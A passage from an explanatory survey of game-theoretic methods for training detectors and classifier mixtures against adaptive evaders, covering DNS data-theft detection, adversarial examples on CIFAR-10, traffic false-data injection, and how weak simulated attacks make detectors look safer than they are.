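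Exact best responses are often too hard to compute, so Martin and Sandholm replace them with learned ones. In one version, a second neural network takes the current strategies as input and outputs a response. Because it can store different responses to different strategies, it doesn't have to relearn from scratch when an opponent's strategy changes. In the other version, each player keeps several candidate responses and uses whichever currently works best.

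The second version can fail if one candidate always wins, because the others then never improve. Martin and Sandholm therefore let every candidate learn in each round, with the better ones learning faster. Both versions reduce only the exploitability that the learned responses reveal, so if those responses miss a good attack, training doesn't push the detector to guard against it.

### Training a detector that sees only a total

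Petrova and colleagues adapted exploitability descent to the game in which the detector sees the sum of the evader's activity and a legitimate user's. Their detector is a small neural network that takes an observation o and outputs an alarm probability φ(o). Each round of training has four steps:

1. The simulated evader tries 256 random actions per feature, improves each one by small changes, and keeps the most profitable.
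2. The program adds this action to records of normal behaviour to simulate what the detector would see.
3. The network's weights take a small step that lowers −(average of ln φ(o) over these observations) + λ × (false-alarm rate − cap).
4. The price λ rises if the false-alarm rate is above the cap, and falls towards zero if it is below.

The multiplier λ has the same role as the multiplier on false alarms in the linear program for the upload game. Because the training program adjusts λ gradually, many of the detectors it produces exceed the false-alarm cap. In a typical run, the evader's gain came close to its final level within 250 rounds. After that, the gain and the false-alarm rate kept oscillating in opposite directions.

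Petrova and colleagues use these fluctuations to build the final detector from two of the intermediate ones. Suppose one detector has 3% false alarms and lets the evader gain up to 70, while another has 8% and limits the gain to 50. Using the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time gives exactly 5% false alarms. The evader then gains at most 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62, and it can reach 62 only if one action is the best response to both detectors, since it must act without knowing which one it faces.

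Petrova and colleagues compared this method with a linear program on a grid. They drew normal behaviour from Gaussian distributions, set the evader's gain to the sum of its features, and capped false alarms at 5%. They limited each computation to 24 hours and 20 gigabytes of memory.

| Features | Grid steps per feature | Time for the grid method | Time for the learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
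| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 seconds | 54 minutes |
| 2 | 80 | 6 seconds | 62 minutes |
| 3 | 12 | 4 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 4 | 5 | 7 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 31 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 10 | None feasible | Did not finish | 3.5 hours |

The grid method was faster with up to five features, but only because the grid became very coarse. The learned detector could still handle 20 features, which took just over 14 hours. With three features, the search for the evader's best response took more than 93% of the training time, and this share grew with the number of features.

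To measure the detectors' quality, Petrova and colleagues first let the detector see the evader's action directly, because the closed-form rule for that case gives a nearly exact solution. They then calculated how much more the evader could gain against each detector than against that solution. The average excess was 6.46% for the learned detector with 20 features, and already above 15% for the grid method with five.

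When the detector saw only the total, there was no near-exact solution to compare with. The two methods gave similar results with one or two features, but with more features the evader gained less against the learned detector. A large grid cell mixes normal and hostile activity, so a detector that must stay within the cap can raise few alarms there, and the evader can exploit this.

The learned detector also kept closer to the cap on new data. With five features, its false-alarm rate was 4.9% with a spread of 0.4 percentage points, while the grid method's was 4.7% with a spread of 5.6 points. A single grid solution could therefore go far over the cap.

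### Data theft through domain-name lookups

Petrova and colleagues' last experiment used 20,000 real lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. A thief can smuggle data out of a network by encoding it in the names that a computer looks up. The detector used three features of each group of lookups within 20 seconds: the total length of the names, how random their characters looked, and the number of special symbols. The thief's gain was the total length multiplied by the randomness.

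Petrova and colleagues compared their detector with four standard anomaly detectors. For each one, they searched 30,000 random actions for the thief's best response. The last column below is the expected gain divided by the gain from an undetected theft.

| Detector | Thief's expected gain | Gain if undetected | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the thief | 58.75 | 146.69 | 40% |
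| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 51% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 46% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 57% |

The thief could gain 46% more against the best standard detector than against the trained one. The isolation forest caught its worst-case thief as often as the trained detector did, but the thief facing the isolation forest attempted a theft about 50% larger. The trained detector's whole advantage over the isolation forest therefore came from making large thefts unprofitable.

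The comparison favours the trained detector, because it was the only one designed around the thief's gain. The thieves were simulated, although the lookups were real, so the results do not show how well the detector would do against a thief with a different goal, such as sending one short password. The comparison also left out the grid method, which can handle three features.

### Training mixtures of classifiers

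Meunier and colleagues proved that the game where the evader moves each signal by at most a fixed distance has no duality gap if both players may randomise. They also gave two algorithms for finding the best mixture of a fixed list of detection rules. One starts with equal weights, then repeatedly finds an attack on the current mixture and shifts weight away from the rules that do badly against that attack.

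After T rounds, the best mixture found has a worst-case error that exceeds the optimum by at most

2δ + 2√L / √T

where δ is the error in the simulated attack, measured by how far it misjudges any rule's error rate. With ten rules and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 6 percentage points, and more rounds reduce it further. If δ is 5 points, however, the first term adds 10 points to the bound however long the algorithm runs. Making δ zero can be very hard, because finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even if every rule is linear.

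The other algorithm avoids this search by sampling possible attacks at random and averaging their effects, with far more weight on the most harmful ones. This makes the problem smooth and convex, so a standard method solves it quickly. But the quality of the answer depends on the sample, and in high dimensions a random sample may contain no attack close to the worst one.

In 2021, Meunier and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks, whose rules also change during training. They alternated between training the networks against attacks on the whole mixture and adjusting each network's weight in the mixture. They reported that mixtures of two to four networks were just over 1 percentage point more accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs than a single network. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and about twelve times as long with four.

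*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also lets the evader randomise. The method draws attacks at random, with more harmful attacks more likely to be chosen. It then adjusts every network slightly to do better against those attacks, and gives more weight in the mixture to the networks that do best.

They prove that an idealised version approaches a mixed equilibrium. In that version, time is continuous, the detector can spread its probability over all possible networks, and the evader responds to the average of all past detectors. The proof does not cover the experiments, which used at most four networks and, to save time, attacked only the latest mixture.

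Their tests on CIFAR-10 used two attacks. The last column gives the accuracy when the attacker can use either one.

| Detector | First attack | Second attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Two networks, 2020 method of Pinot and colleagues | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Four networks, 2021 method | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Four networks, 2023 method | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

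The 2021 method's small advantage over a single network disappeared in this test, while the 2023 method gained about 2 points. The 2020 method did best against the first attack, whose objective it had used in training, and worst when the attacker had a choice.

These experiments compared the training methods on the networks in use in 2023, so they do not show what current classifiers can do. The 2025 results of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues allow for gains much larger than 2 points on some data with more than two classes, but do not show how to train a mixture that achieves them.

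### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a version of the double oracle method for games too large for exact best responses. PSRO approximates each player's best response by training a new policy, which is a rule that chooses the player's next action from what the player has observed. It does this by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its policy by trial and error in a simulator.

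Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, applied PSRO to navigation apps that estimate traffic from users' phones. Someone had earlier made Google Maps report a traffic jam by slowly pulling a cart full of phones along a street. In the paper's game, the attacker adds false delays to the travel times that drivers see, so that they take worse routes. The detector sees the same travel times and decides at each moment whether to raise the alarm, which ends the attack if it is correct.

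The attacker tries to maximise total travel time and the detector tries to minimise it. The false delays have no limit, because larger ones are easier to detect. Detection is difficult partly because a successful attack also causes real congestion as drivers change their routes.

False alarms also add to the detector's losses. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot affect these losses, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. This is doubtful if the attacker can gain by waiting, because an alarm counts as false when no attack is under way, and the attacker decides when to attack. The argument did work for Dritsoula and colleagues, whose false alarms came from normal users.

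The study used two artificial road networks and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 intersections and 76 road segments. PSRO ran for ten rounds, each training a new attacker for 5 million simulated steps and a new detector for 2 million. At the reported 198 steps per second for Sioux Falls, training would take about four days.

Eghtesad and colleagues then tested each player's final mixture against simpler alternatives. The simpler attackers added delays in proportion to traffic or at random in one part of the network. The simpler detector raised an alarm when travel times were improbable under a statistical model of normal traffic.

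| Road network | Advantage over the best alternative attack | Advantage over the best alternative defence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 intersections | 19% | 4% |
| 20 intersections | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 22% | 14% |

Each of these comparisons used 64 simulated runs, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0002, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The study also gives figures of 35%, 24% and 38% for the detector's effect in limiting the change in travel time under the strongest attack. It is unclear whether travel times rose by these amounts or the detector prevented increases of that size.

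The results show that the trained players beat a few particular opponents, but not that they are at an equilibrium. Eghtesad and colleagues acknowledge that double oracle's guarantee does not hold when best responses are only approximate. They conclude from experiments that the method converges within a few rounds in practice, but they do not measure exploitability.

One could estimate how close the final detector is to its equilibrium strategy by freezing it and training new attackers against it, from different starting points and with different methods. If one of them did much better than the attacker's final mixture, the detector would not be close to equilibrium. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle strategies, which exploit those opponents' weaknesses but are easy to exploit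 themselves.

### When the simulated evader searches poorly

Simulated attacks give only a lower bound on a detector's worst-case error, so a poor search for attacks makes the detector look safer than it is. The problem is worse if the designer uses the same search for training and testing. Training removes the weaknesses that the search can find, so the test finds few even though others remain.

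The three-point example of Meunier and colleagues shows how much an attack can underestimate a detector's error rate. The detector tosses a coin to choose between a rule that raises the alarm when −x − ½ is positive and one that raises it when x − ½ is positive. Many attacks look for the direction in which a detector's score changes fastest. Here the average of the two scores is −½ everywhere, so an attack that follows the average never moves a signal. A designer who relied on this attack would measure an error rate of 25%, while the true worst case is 75%.

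Real mixtures of networks had the same kind of problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that the gains Pinot and colleagues had reported on CIFAR-10 gave a false sense of security, because the standard attack used in the test was poorly suited to mixtures. An attack designed for mixtures was much more successful.

A weak search can also lead a designer to choose the wrong detector. Meunier and colleagues saved versions of their mixture of five networks during training and selected the one from round 198, which did best against a 20-step attack. Against a stronger 100-step attack, that version classified 45.3% of images correctly, while the version from round 101 classified 47.6% correctly.

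Petrova and colleagues checked their search by repeating it 10,000 times, each time using 30,000 new random actions to estimate the thief's best gain against the trained detector. The estimates ranged only from 58.37 to 58.75. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of search has no theoretical guarantee.

A small spread shows only that the searches agree with one another. If a very profitable action lies in a tiny part of the space, nearly every search will miss it, and the estimates will agree on the wrong answer. The number of repetitions is more informative. The searches tried 300 million actions in total. If these were independent and spread evenly, they had a 95% chance of hitting any given region that fills one hundred-millionth of the space. With three features, a cube of that size covers only about 0.2% of each feature's range. The thief could therefore do much better only through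 a very narrow gap in the detector's coverage.

The tests with more features were far less thorough. With 20 features, Petrova and colleagues tried 40,000 random actions per detector. A cube that covers half of every feature's range fills about a millionth of that space, so the search would miss it 96% of the time. They also left out the small improvements that the simulated evader made during training, which made the test easier than the training in that respect.

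This makes the learned detector's excess of 6.46% with 20 features more likely to be too low than too high. Against the near-exact rule, every action worth more than the value of the game earns the evader the same amount, so a random search easily finds the best gain. A neural network may have gaps where an action earns much more, and a random search can miss them.

Designers can reduce these errors by testing with several kinds of attack, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues did, and by using a stronger search in the final test than in training. Each better attack raises the estimated worst case, but the true one may be higher. In small games, designers can compute the worst case exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses linear programs to compute exact best responses, which removes the sampling error. A designer can test a training method this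 way on a version of the game with two or three features, but success there does not guarantee success with twenty, where good attacks are much harder to find.
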